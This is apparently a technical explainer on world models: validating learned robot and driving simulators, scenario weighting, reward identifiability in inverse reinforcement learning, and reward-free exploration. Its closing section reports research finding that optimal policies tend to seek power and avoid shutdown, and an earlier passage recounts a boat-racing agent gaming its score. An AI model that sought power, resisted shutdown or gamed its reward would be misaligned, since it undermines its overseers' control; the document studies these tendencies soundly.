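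An accurate model that correctly identifies the effects of actions does answer many other questions:

- What is likely to happen if the car brakes now, and how likely is each outcome?
- How do the results of braking and swerving differ, on average, in situations like this one?
- Which sequence of actions is most likely to bring the car to a stated place within a stated time?
- How often would a given driving policy lead to a collision over the next thousand kilometres?
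- If the road were wet, and the model represents how water affects grip, how would these answers change?
- Given a numerical trade-off between delay and risk, which policy has the best expected score?

Someone has to supply the trade-off to answer the last question. Richens and Everitt also prove that a correct causal model is enough to find the best decision for any utility defined on its variables, which is the converse of their main result.

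## Comparisons of learned simulators with real robots and roads

The simulation lemma uses a model's error to bound the difference between a policy's expected return in the model and in reality, but nobody can measure that error in every state a policy might reach. A more practical check is to run the same policies in the model and in reality and compare how often they succeed. If the success rates match, engineers can screen new policies in the model and test only the promising ones on the robot.

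### Scoring the agreement

In the test, several policies each attempt the same set of tasks on a real robot. The model then generates a video of each attempt from a photograph of the same starting scene, and a person or a vision-language model marks each video as a success or a failure. Every policy ends up with a real success rate and a simulated one.

The simplest score is the average difference between the two rates, in percentage points. Most studies also report the *Pearson correlation*, $r$, which measures how close the pairs of rates lie to a straight line and equals 1 when they lie exactly on an upward-sloping one. If three policies succeed 60%, 40% and 20% of the time on the robot but 30%, 20% and 10% in the model, the correlation is 1 even though every rate in the model is half the real one. Such a model can be used to pick the best of the three policies, but not to decide whether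 that policy is good enough.

*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the policies. It treats every swap of two neighbours alike, whether they differ by 1 point or by 30. The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, takes the size of the gap into account. If $s_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and there are $K$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\,\max_{j \ne i}\; |s_i - s_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the model puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

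If three policies have real success rates of 50%, 48% and 20%, a model that swaps the top two has an MMRV of about 0.013, because their rates differ by only 2 points. One that ranks the best policy last has an MMRV of about 0.21.

### Replayed actions and policies that react

In *open-loop* evaluation, a real robot first does the task, and the model then receives the commands the robot carried out. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the policy chooses an action based on a generated frame, receives the next generated frame and continues from there.

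A high correlation means less in the open-loop case. Recorded commands contain clues about what really happened. If a cup slipped and the policy went back for it, the recording includes the second reach. Because robots usually reach again after failing, a model could use that reach to show a failed first grasp, even if it is bad at predicting slips. The policy also never has to respond to the model's mistakes. In a closed loop, a distorted image of a cup may lead the policy to do something it would never do in a real kitchen, and that action affects every later frame.

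Open-loop evaluation uses actions recorded from a real run of the policy, so the engineer already knows how the run ended. It can validate a world model, but a model that reduces the need for real trials has to work in a closed loop, where the policy reacts to generated frames. Both kinds of test are common. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) lists WorldEval and EnerVerse-AC as systems that score recorded actions, and WorldGym, Ctrl-World and GE-Sim as closed-loop systems.

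### What the robot studies found

The closest agreement with real robots comes from an open-loop test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HF-WM, a video model trained to predict failures as well as successes. The test covered six policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard for robot policies, each on the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 evaluations. In each evaluation, HF-WM generated a video from the first image and the recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged the result. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, a rank correlation of 0.956 and an average difference of 2.41 percentage points. The MMRV was 0.002 rather than zero because the model tied two policies whose real results differed by a single success.

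Six policies are a small sample, even if each one is run many times. If we treat them as a random draw from a larger population and make the usual statistical assumptions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.84 to nearly 1. The true correlation is probably high, but the sample is too small to estimate it to three decimal places.

Wu and Gao ran a similar test with seven RoboArena policies on OSCAR, a smaller model they trained on one graphics processor. They kept 65 sessions in which they could estimate the camera's position well, so the results apply to fairly clean recordings. OSCAR's correlation was 0.852, with a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.98, and its average error was 1.73 points. To rank the policies, they had GPT-5 compare 1,365 pairs of the policies' videos, which gave a rank correlation of 0.750. They report an MMRV of 0.571, but they measure it in leaderboard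 places, with a maximum of 6, so it can't be compared with HF-WM's.

Which model is best can also depend on the measure. OSCAR receives the actions as a second video of a stick-figure arm moving against a black background. A version that received them as a compressed list of numbers instead had a slightly higher Pearson correlation, 0.867, but a lower rank correlation, 0.643, and an MMRV two and a half times as large.

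Some of the error comes from the judge. Wu and Gao gave GPT-5 100 videos of real robots that people had already labelled, half of them successes. It recognized 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. With a perfect simulator and this judge, a policy with a true success rate of $p$ would appear to have a rate of

$$0.66\,p + 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.56\,p.$$

A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 55% of the time. Because the formula is linear, this bias would make the success rates wrong but leave the Pearson correlation mostly intact. The accuracy of OSCAR's rates is therefore a little puzzling. Most of the true rates may have been near 23%, where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel. Or the videos may have shown too many successes, and the judge missed some of them.

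In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used people rather than an automatic judge to label the videos, and the labellers didn't know which model had made each one. The team replayed 240 runs by four policies on three two-armed tasks. Their model's success rates were off by 7.08 points on average, compared with 12.92 for Ctrl-World. Each rate comes from ten runs, so a single run changes it by 10 points, which is more than their model's average error.

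This test used RoboTwin, a hand-built simulator, as its reference instead of a real robot. RoboTwin can restore exactly the same starting scene for every policy, which is hard to do with real objects. But agreement with RoboTwin shows only that the learned model has captured RoboTwin's physics, including any errors. DreamTrue had also trained on RoboTwin recordings, while Wu and Gao list only a real-robot dataset as Ctrl-World's training data. Unless Li and colleagues adapted Ctrl-World first, some of its disadvantage may come from not having trained on RoboTwin.

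Closed-loop results are weaker. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) tested three policies on 17 tabletop tasks using the WorldGym protocol. In this protocol, policies act inside a video model and a vision-language model, in this case Claude Opus 5.5, judges the outcome. With a standard design, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.51.

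Scardecchia and Yang then reduced the computation their simulator needs. Like Dreamer 4, their models generate frames by removing noise in steps. Cutting the number of steps from ten to two lowered the standard model's correlation from 0.51 to 0.21, which makes it a poor guide to which policy does better on which task. A team that validates its simulator at full quality and then speeds it up for everyday use would need to validate it again.

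Another of their models, whose encoder had learned to produce latent states that are easy to predict from the previous state and action, showed no drop in correlation with fewer steps. Its correlation was 0.62 with ten steps and 0.67 with two. That difference is not statistically significant, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.07 and comes from a single trained model. The gap at two steps between 0.67 and 0.21 is much too large to dismiss in this way.

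| Model | Policies and trials | Does the policy react to generated frames? | Compared with | Judge | Pearson $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | No | Real robots | GPT-5 | 0.983 |
| OSCAR | 7 policies, 65 sessions each | No | Real robots | GPT-5 | 0.852 |
| DreamTrue | 4 policies, 60 scenes each | No | RoboTwin simulator | People | 0.964 |
| Standard model of Scardecchia and Yang | 3 policies, 17 tasks | Yes | Real robots | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.51 |
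| Their model with predictable latent states | 3 policies, 17 tasks | Yes | Real robots | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.62 |

The drop from 0.98 to about 0.5 can't be attributed to closing the loop alone. Scardecchia and Yang also used small models, with about 64 million parameters, and calculated the correlation across individual tasks. HF-WM's correlation compares averages over 90 sessions, in which many random errors cancel. Running one model both open-loop and closed-loop on the same policies would show how much the loop matters, but none of these studies did so.

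Google DeepMind has tested a much larger video generator, Veo, on its own robot policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. It reports that the simulator predicted which versions would do better, even in scenes edited to include new objects or backgrounds, where nobody had recorded the policies before. The Gemini Robotics team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behavior, which is hard to justify doing on real equipment. This is the most ambitious of the robot studies, though Google DeepMind developed the policies and also built and assessed the simulator.

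### Successes that never happened

Learned simulators sometimes show a robot succeeding when it failed. For example, the robot misses a cup, but in the generated video the cup rises with the gripper. The usual explanation is that the simulators learn from robot recordings, most of which show successes. Hafner and colleagues tried to avoid the same bias in Dreamer 4. In the DreamTrue test, 144 of 240 runs failed in RoboTwin. Ctrl-World showed 26 of those failures as successes, and DreamTrue showed 12.

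Ctrl-World's false successes were most common on tasks where the policies rarely succeeded, so the hardest tasks looked easier than they were. These errors matter because engineers are most likely to use a simulator for tasks that a robot can't yet do reliably. They could also harm training, since a policy rewarded for missed grasps wouldn't learn to correct them.

An overall success rate can hide errors in individual outcomes. DreamTrue got 23 of 240 outcomes wrong, showing 12 real failures as successes and 11 real successes as failures. These errors nearly cancel, so its overall success rate is off by just 0.4 points.

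Recording more failures takes expensive robot time, so Tu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both altered the actions in recordings of successful attempts instead. For instance, they moved the gripper's path a few centimetres or, in HF-WM's case, reopened the gripper after a grasp. No video shows what the altered actions would have led to, so the model generates several possible videos, other networks score how plausible each one looks, and training favors the videos with better scores. Three human raters judged DreamTrue's videos of 160 altered action sequences by majority vote. The share with a faulty interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

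When Tu and colleagues rewarded HF-WM only for physical plausibility, it tended to produce motion that contradicted the commands or scenes in which almost nothing moved, since a still scene breaks no laws of physics. They had to add a reward for following the actions. They also found that written task descriptions caused problems, because the video might follow the words instead of the robot's commands, so they give HF-WM the same uninformative sentence with every robot clip.

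Plausibility is also a weaker standard than accuracy. If a robot bumps a cup, the cup might fall over or wobble and stay upright. A video of either would look plausible, and a network that was never given the true outcome can't identify the correct one. Li and colleagues also point out that because their model and its scorer both work from images, the scorer may accept a physically wrong interaction when the gripper blocks the view of an object.

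### Actions unlike the demonstrations

Policies that are still learning often move in ways that no expert would. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, built a test called WorldEcho to find out what video models do with such movements. It consists of 1,750 action sequences for 50 tasks, from five sources:

- expert demonstrations, as a baseline;
- expert actions replayed from a different starting scene, where they may fail;
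- expert actions with small changes;
- actions chosen by trained policies;
- actions drawn from the whole range that the robot can carry out.

Chen and colleagues ran every sequence in RoboTwin to get the correct result. To measure where the robot's gripper went in each generated video, they used a network that estimates its position and angle from the images. On RoboTwin's own videos, this network was off by an average of 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees, which is accurate enough for the purpose. A separate check rejected videos in which the arm blurred, broke apart or disappeared. A model received a fixed penalty for each rejected video, so it couldn't score well by failing to draw the robot.

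Six models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse on the other four kinds of action. The error in the gripper's path grew by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of rejected videos rose by about 3 to 7 percentage points. An error of 3 centimetres is often enough to make a gripper knock over a cup instead of holding it. A developer who tests only on held-out demonstrations would miss this, since the models handle those actions best.

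Chen and colleagues reduced Ctrl-World's overall error from 0.038 to 0.029 by training it on a wider range of actions. The same change reduced the overall error of Motus, another of the models, from 0.071 to 0.037.

Their own model, WorldSync, adds two training objectives to the wider data. One makes the network's internal features predict how the gripper will move. The other uses pairs of runs, $A$ and $B$, that start from the same scene but use different actions. Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the compressed true videos. The network starts from identical noise in both cases and outputs $v^A$ and $v^B$, each of which should equal the noise minus the true video. Since the noise is the same, it cancels in the difference, and training can minimize

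$$\big\lVert (v^A - v^B) - (x^B - x^A) \big\rVert^2.$$

This penalizes a network that generates nearly the same future for both actions, even if each video looks reasonable by itself. Two versions of WorldSync had the lowest errors in the WorldEcho test.

Chen and colleagues then trained policies with WorldSync, which succeeded more often than policies trained with the expert-only version of Ctrl-World, both in simulation and on four real tasks with three robot platforms. Because that version of Ctrl-World was trained only on demonstrations, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better data from that of the new objectives. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating a better policy as proof of an accurate model. Generated videos could help a policy by showing it more varied scenes, even if they show the wrong results of the robot's actions.

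Scardecchia and Yang used an easier check that needs no simulator. They gave their models the actions from a different recording and measured how much worse the predictions became. On the kind of robot set-up the models had trained on, pixel error rose by between 62% and 102%, so the models were clearly using the actions. On unfamiliar set-ups it rose by only 20% to 26%. Some of the difference arises because the replacement actions there came from the same task and so were probably more similar. The predictions on unfamiliar set-ups were also much worse to begin with, which left less room for wrong actions to increase the error.

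### Good pictures and good decisions

*World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark for video models that agents use to plan, measured how often agents succeeded in four simulated environments when they planned with different models. Visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and how accurately the generated video followed the agent's actions mattered more. Comparing models by how closely their frames match a recording, which is the easiest method, can therefore be misleading. Additional training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator.

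The robot studies contain similar cases. Before its training on altered actions, DreamTrue matched real recordings more closely than GE-Sim 2.0 and had the highest score in its comparison on an index of 15 quality measures. Yet when the actions were altered, 48% of its videos contained a faulty interaction, compared with 7.5% for GE-Sim 2.0. In tests by Scardecchia and Yang, a model that learned to recover the robot's action from two neighbouring latent states produced more accurate images with two sampling steps than the model with the most predictable latent states. Its correlation with real success rates was lower (0.51 against 0.67), but the standard errors were 0.07 to 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

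A model that ranks policies very well can still be much less helpful for choosing actions. Tu and colleagues adapted HF-WM to 90 simulated household tasks and used it to guide the text-instructed policy $\pi_{0.5}$. At each decision, the policy proposed four short sequences of actions, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and another network picked the one that looked best. The success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%, which would be two extra tasks if the robot attempted each task once.

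The gain is modest for a model with a correlation of 0.983, but choosing an action is harder than ranking policies. To rank policies, HF-WM only had to get the averages over 90 sessions right, but to choose an action it had to distinguish four attempts by the same policy in the same scene, where the best choice may depend on a few millimetres. The network that picked the best result could also be wrong. A high correlation in policy evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready for planning.

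### Simulated driving and real roads

Robotaxi companies have more reason than most to rely on simulation, because they can't stage a near-collision with a child on a public street. In *The Waymo World Model* (2026), Waymo described a simulator based on Genie 3 that generates camera images together with lidar, the laser measurements of distance that Waymo's cars use. Engineers can specify how the car drives, arrange the road and the other road users, or type a request for a change such as different weather. The simulator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a test scene.

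Waymo built its learned simulator mainly because its cars seldom or never meet certain events, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. When it announced the simulator, Waymo said its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. Waymo can also use the simulator to go back to a situation in which a car yielded and ask whether it could safely have driven on. In the CARLA experiments by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, models of driving did poorly on this kind of question, at least when given only the video from before the decision.

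One way to check a driving simulator is to start it from a recorded scene, give it the actions the real car took, and compare the result with the recording. As with robots, this is an open-loop test. It stops working once the simulated car does something the real car didn't. If the simulated car brakes earlier than in the recording and the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths, a vehicle behind it may hit it. The simulated drivers have to react, and there is no recording of how the real ones would have reacted.

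Researchers check whether simulated traffic behaves like real traffic overall. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali and colleagues, 2023), a program is given about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. It scores higher when the speeds, distances between vehicles, collisions and departures from the road in the real continuation are more probable given their spread across the 32 versions. Simulated drivers who are too polite or too reckless therefore lower the score. But ordinary recordings contain very few crashes, so a program can score well and still be wrong about what people do in the last second before a crash.

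Even a large fleet has too little data on the worst outcomes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-1.09\,n/10^8}$, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no more deadly than average. This is more than Waymo had driven when it announced its simulator, and new software can make the old miles less informative. Simulation is attractive because these events are so rare, but their rarity also means there is little real data to check the simulations against.

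### How the choice of scenarios changes a pass rate

Suppose the simulator were perfect. A company would still have to decide which scenes to test and how much each should count. If scenes of type $k$ have weight $w_k$ and the car fails a share $f_k$ of them, its overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The simulator supplies $f_k$, but the weights have to come from somewhere else, and they can determine which of two driving programs looks better. In this made-up example, program A is smoother in ordinary traffic and program B is better in emergencies.

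| | Failures in ordinary scenes | Failures in emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.01% | 20% |
| Program B | 0.1% | 5% |

In a test suite that is half ordinary scenes and half emergencies, A passes about 90.0% of the tests and B passes about 97.4%.

The scenes can also be weighted by how often they occur. If 100 in every million are emergencies, A fails about 120 scenes per million (100 ordinary scenes and 20 emergencies) and B fails about 1,005 (1,000 ordinary scenes and 5 emergencies), so A now looks about eight times as safe.

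But most people would consider hitting a pedestrian worse than a clumsy lane change. If a failure in an emergency does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, A's total is 20,100 and B's is 6,000, so B is ahead again even though the simulator and the two programs haven't changed. Road data can help to estimate how often each scene occurs, but deciding how much each failure should count requires a judgment about harm.

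Generative simulators can easily produce scenes whose real-world frequency is hard to estimate. An engineer can generate a thousand scenes with elephants in an afternoon, but can learn almost nothing from road data about how much weight to give them. If they receive the same weight as other scenes, a developer could raise the pass rate by improving the car's response to elephants without improving its handling of cyclists. Leaving a scene out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A pass rate is hard to interpret without the list of scenarios, their weights and the definition of a failure.

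### What company accounts cannot establish

Waymo's announcement shows what its simulator can generate, but it doesn't report how often simulated outcomes matched real ones or how often the generated scenes failed. Convincing videos can't replace these figures, because appearance and accuracy were only loosely connected in the robot studies. Waymo may not know how realistic its simulated tornado is, since there may be no real lidar recording of one to compare it with.

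The safety record of Waymo's cars can't validate Waymo's simulator. A good record would reflect the whole service, including its sensors, maps, choice of cities and remote staff, so it would not show how much the simulator contributed or whether its predictions were right. A company could have an excellent record with an inaccurate simulator if its engineers knew which simulated results to ignore.

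A more informative test would resemble the ones for robots. Before releasing new software, the company would publish its scenarios and weights and a forecast of hard stops and minor collisions per million miles. An independent group could then compare the forecast with what happened on the road. These events are common enough to count within months, and the comparison would cover the policy's reactions, the other drivers and the choice of scenarios. It would still provide little evidence about fatal crashes. Any forecast of those has to rely on reconstructions of past crashes and on assumptions about how minor incidents relate to serious ones.

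## Why a model of consequences does not determine a goal

Whether driving program A or B was better depended on how much a failure in an emergency counted, even though the simulator stayed the same. The same can be true of a single choice between two actions. A controlled Markov process determines the probability of every consequence of every policy, but it doesn't rank the consequences.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot can take two routes to a ward. The fast route takes 2 minutes, with a 5% chance of knocking over a cart. The safe route takes 4 minutes and never hits anything. If knocking over a cart is as bad as $c$ minutes of delay, the fast route is on average as bad as a trip of $2 + 0.05c$ minutes with no collision. The robot should therefore take the fast route if $c$ is below 40 and the safe route if $c$ is above 40, and at exactly 40 the two are equally good.

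Part of $c$ is a matter of fact. A simulator could predict that a nurse will need 15 minutes to pick everything up. But someone still has to decide whether a minute of the nurse's time matters as much as a minute's delay to the delivery. A more detailed simulator would describe both in more detail without settling how to weigh them.

Better predictions matter for some values of $c$. If the hospital knows only that the risk is between 3% and 7%, the routes could tie at any $c$ from $2/0.07 \approx 29$ to $2/0.03 \approx 67$. A more accurate simulator can change the choice only when $c$ is in that range. At $c = 20$ the fast route is better even if the risk is 7%, and at $c = 100$ the safe route is better even if it is 3%. At $c = 40$, if 3% and 7% are equally likely, learning the true risk saves an average of 0.4 minutes per trip.

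The point holds for any controlled Markov process. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that for any fixed rule assigning an action to each state, one can define a reward of +1 for following the rule and −1 for departing from it. Every such rule is therefore the best policy for some reward, so the transition probabilities alone do not rule out any of them.

### Model, goal and policy

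Planning starts from a model and a goal and produces a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a model and a policy and looks for the goal, usually as a reward. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *General agents contain world models*) starts from a policy and the goals it can pursue, and recovers the model.

Their goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then turning on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal can also offer alternatives joined by "or". Its *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. One can then calculate from its policy an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with

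$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, a depth of 51 and no failures, the bound is 0.1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes a depth of 201.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and follow a deterministic policy.

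The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. In the hospital, an experimenter could give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Ring a bell, then take the fast route 25 times and knock over the cart at most $k$ times.
- Flash a light, then take the fast route 25 times and knock over the cart more than $k$ times.

Someone puts the cart back after each trip. The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. With a true risk of 5%, 25 trips pass without a knock 28% of the time and with at most one knock 64% of the time. A perfect agent therefore flashes the light when $k = 0$ and rings the bell when $k = 1$, and the experimenter estimates the risk as 1 in 25, or 4%. Each trip adds two subgoals and the signal at the start adds one, for a depth of 51.

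At that depth, the error bound for a 5% risk is about 0.044, almost as large as the risk itself. Guaranteeing an error of at most 2 percentage points takes a depth of 239, or 119 trips. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon may not have to learn about rare transitions. An agent can therefore be very capable without accurately estimating the risk of an accident.

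The theorem is about what the agent knows, and it takes the agent's goals as given. The experimenter chooses every goal, including the one that requires knocking over the cart repeatedly. A general agent in this sense can pursue that goal or the alternative, so we cannot infer from its accurate model which goals it will be given.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even a perfect one, reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce an immediate result.

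They also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The theorem shows that the policy carries the same information as a model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

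*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to policies that involve chance. The extended result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that fails half the time could be choosing between the alternatives by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 in the example with $P = 0.5$.

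The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if all states look the same to it. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails for some environments if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if slow success counts for less than fast success, as in the hospital robot's case.

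### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive because people often find it easier to show what they want than to write it down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving, where it is hard to say exactly how to trade off different aims. A hospital that can't put a number on $c$ could instead record the routes its best porters take.

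Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. If $R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ contains those for taking action $a$ in every state, the policy is optimal when, for every $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

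The inverse matrix times $R$ gives the total discounted reward from each state under the observed policy, and the inequality requires that no single departure from the policy increases that total. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequality. So does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it, or the sum of any two such rewards. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This gives a definite reward, but the rule for choosing it does not come from the behaviour.

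If a porter always takes the safe route when the risk is 5%, we can conclude only that $c$ is at least 40. Values of 41 and a million fit equally well. Watching the same porter at other risk levels can narrow the range. For example, if the porter takes the fast route when the risk is 3%, $c$ can't be above 67.

Some rewards remain indistinguishable as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose a new reward adds

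$$\gamma\,\psi(s') - \psi(s)$$

whenever the porter moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\psi$ is any function of the state. This is *potential shaping*. In effect it pays the porter for entering the lift lobby and takes the payment back, adjusted for the discount, on the way out. Over a long journey these payments cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting point, so the best policy doesn't change.

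*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together rewards that can't be distinguished using a given kind of data. A learning algorithm using that data could end up with any reward in the group.

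Mistakes can make behaviour more informative. A porter who usually picks the better route, but less reliably when the two are close, reveals how much better one of them is. Suppose the probability of taking the fast route is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(0.05c - 2)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how noisy the porter's choices are. If the porter takes the fast route 27% of the time and $\tau = 1$, then $c$ is about 60. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents with this kind of regular randomness, for which the problem is much more tractable. Even so, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a fixed environment the data determine the reward only up to potential shaping, and not at all for actions that the agent never takes. The estimate also depends on $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 2, the same 27% implies that $c$ is about 80.

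In practice nobody knows $\tau$, and people's mistakes are not random in such a simple way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$, and for any policy and any reward there is a planner that connects them. All of the following fit a porter who always takes the safe route:

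| What the porter wants | How the porter plans |
|---|---|
| Quick trips and intact carts, with $c$ above 40 | Picks the best route |
| Slow trips and knocked-over carts, with the same weights | Always picks the worst route |
| To take the safe route, whatever happens afterwards | Picks the most rewarding next action |
| Nothing | Takes the safe route out of habit |

More data won't eliminate any of these explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and the environment. They show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner. The second explanation needs only a few more instructions than the first, because it reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. The last two are about as short as any explanation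 can be.

This argument is weaker because program length depends on the programming language, so the result covers only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The further claim, that a sensible account of human wants and biases would be much longer than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, more so for chocolate than for wine. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture and is more troubling, because an assistant that got the sign wrong would work directly against the person it was meant to help.

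People nevertheless judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They see the need for these assumptions as an instance of David Hume's claim that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without a further premise. Inverse reinforcement learning can work well with such assumptions. *Assistance games*, in which a machine stays uncertain about a person's goal, also rely on them.

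Even if the porter's goal could be inferred perfectly, the hospital would still have to decide whether its robot should share it. For example, porters might avoid the fast route because they would get the blame if a cart were knocked over, and the hospital may not want the robot to take that blame into account.

### Rewards that seem to come with the environment

Most reinforcement-learning software appears to contradict the idea that a goal is separate from a model of consequences. A program sends an action to the environment and gets back a new observation and a reward, as if the reward were another physical fact. In an Atari game, the program does observe the score, and a model can learn to predict it.

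Predicting a number doesn't make it worth increasing. If the hospital put up a screen that counted knocked-over carts, an accurate model would predict what the screen will show. The robot could use that prediction to keep the count low or to push it up, and the physics of the screen doesn't determine which it should do. A designer has to connect the number to the robot's choices and decide which direction is good.

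The designer may also give the agent the wrong number to maximize. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent earned a high score by driving in circles and crashing instead of finishing the course. The score was part of the environment, but it did not capture the goal people had in mind.

A learned reward predictor, such as the ones in DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, gets its goal from the reward labels in its training data, so an engineer still has to choose that goal. Suppose two engineers train the same network on the same recordings of the hospital robot, but one labels each knocked-over cart as a loss of 10 minutes and the other as a loss of 100. The two models can make identical predictions about where the robot and the carts will end up, but a planner that uses the first will take the fast route, and a planner that uses the second will take the safe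 one.

### Preparing for any reward

An agent can also learn a model before anyone chooses its goal. In *reward-free exploration*, it explores an environment without receiving any reward and builds the model from what it observes. When someone later supplies a reward, the agent uses the model to plan for it without collecting more data.

The simulation lemma explains why this can work. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ does not depend on the reward, so a model with a small $\epsilon_T$ everywhere is safe to use with any reward between 0 and 1 chosen later.

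This is a good reason to learn a model before settling on an objective, especially if many users will want different things from it. The agent still needs an objective, though, since it can't plan for the hospital until someone supplies $c$.

Exploration also needs an objective. A typical method rewards the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen, or for reducing its uncertainty. The designer chooses this reward, and it can conflict with what people want. Estimating a 5% risk to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 trips along the fast route, which would knock over about 23 carts. A hospital that would set $c$ at 1,000 wouldn't allow that, so the designer needs a rough idea of the objective before the agent explores.

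### Subgoals that serve most objectives

A model may still help predict some of what an agent will do, whatever its goal. A robot with a flat battery can neither protect carts nor knock them over, so charging the battery helps with both. If the same first steps help with most goals, developers could use a model to identify those steps before anyone has chosen a goal.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, makes this idea precise. It covers environments with finitely many states and an agent that follows the best policy for a reward attached to those states. Suppose the hospital robot can end its shift by entering a cupboard and staying there, or it can go to a hallway and from there to the ward, the pharmacy or the laundry, where it will stay. Only the final location affects the reward. If the rewards for the four final locations are drawn independently from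 the same continuous distribution, each location is equally likely to be the best, so going to the hallway is optimal three times out of four.

A related measure in the paper, POWER, is based on how much reward the agent could obtain from a state, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the robot's expected reward is 0.75 from the hallway, where it can choose the best of three, and 0.5 from the cupboard. Under conditions like these, optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

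*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument beyond perfect agents to any procedure that decides by the expected utility of outcomes, and to many others that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing their parameters. For trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts a tendency to seek power only insofar as the learned policy optimizes the reward it was trained on.

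The result holds for most rewards, but not all. A robot rewarded for being in the cupboard, for example, goes straight there. Leading to more power also doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3.

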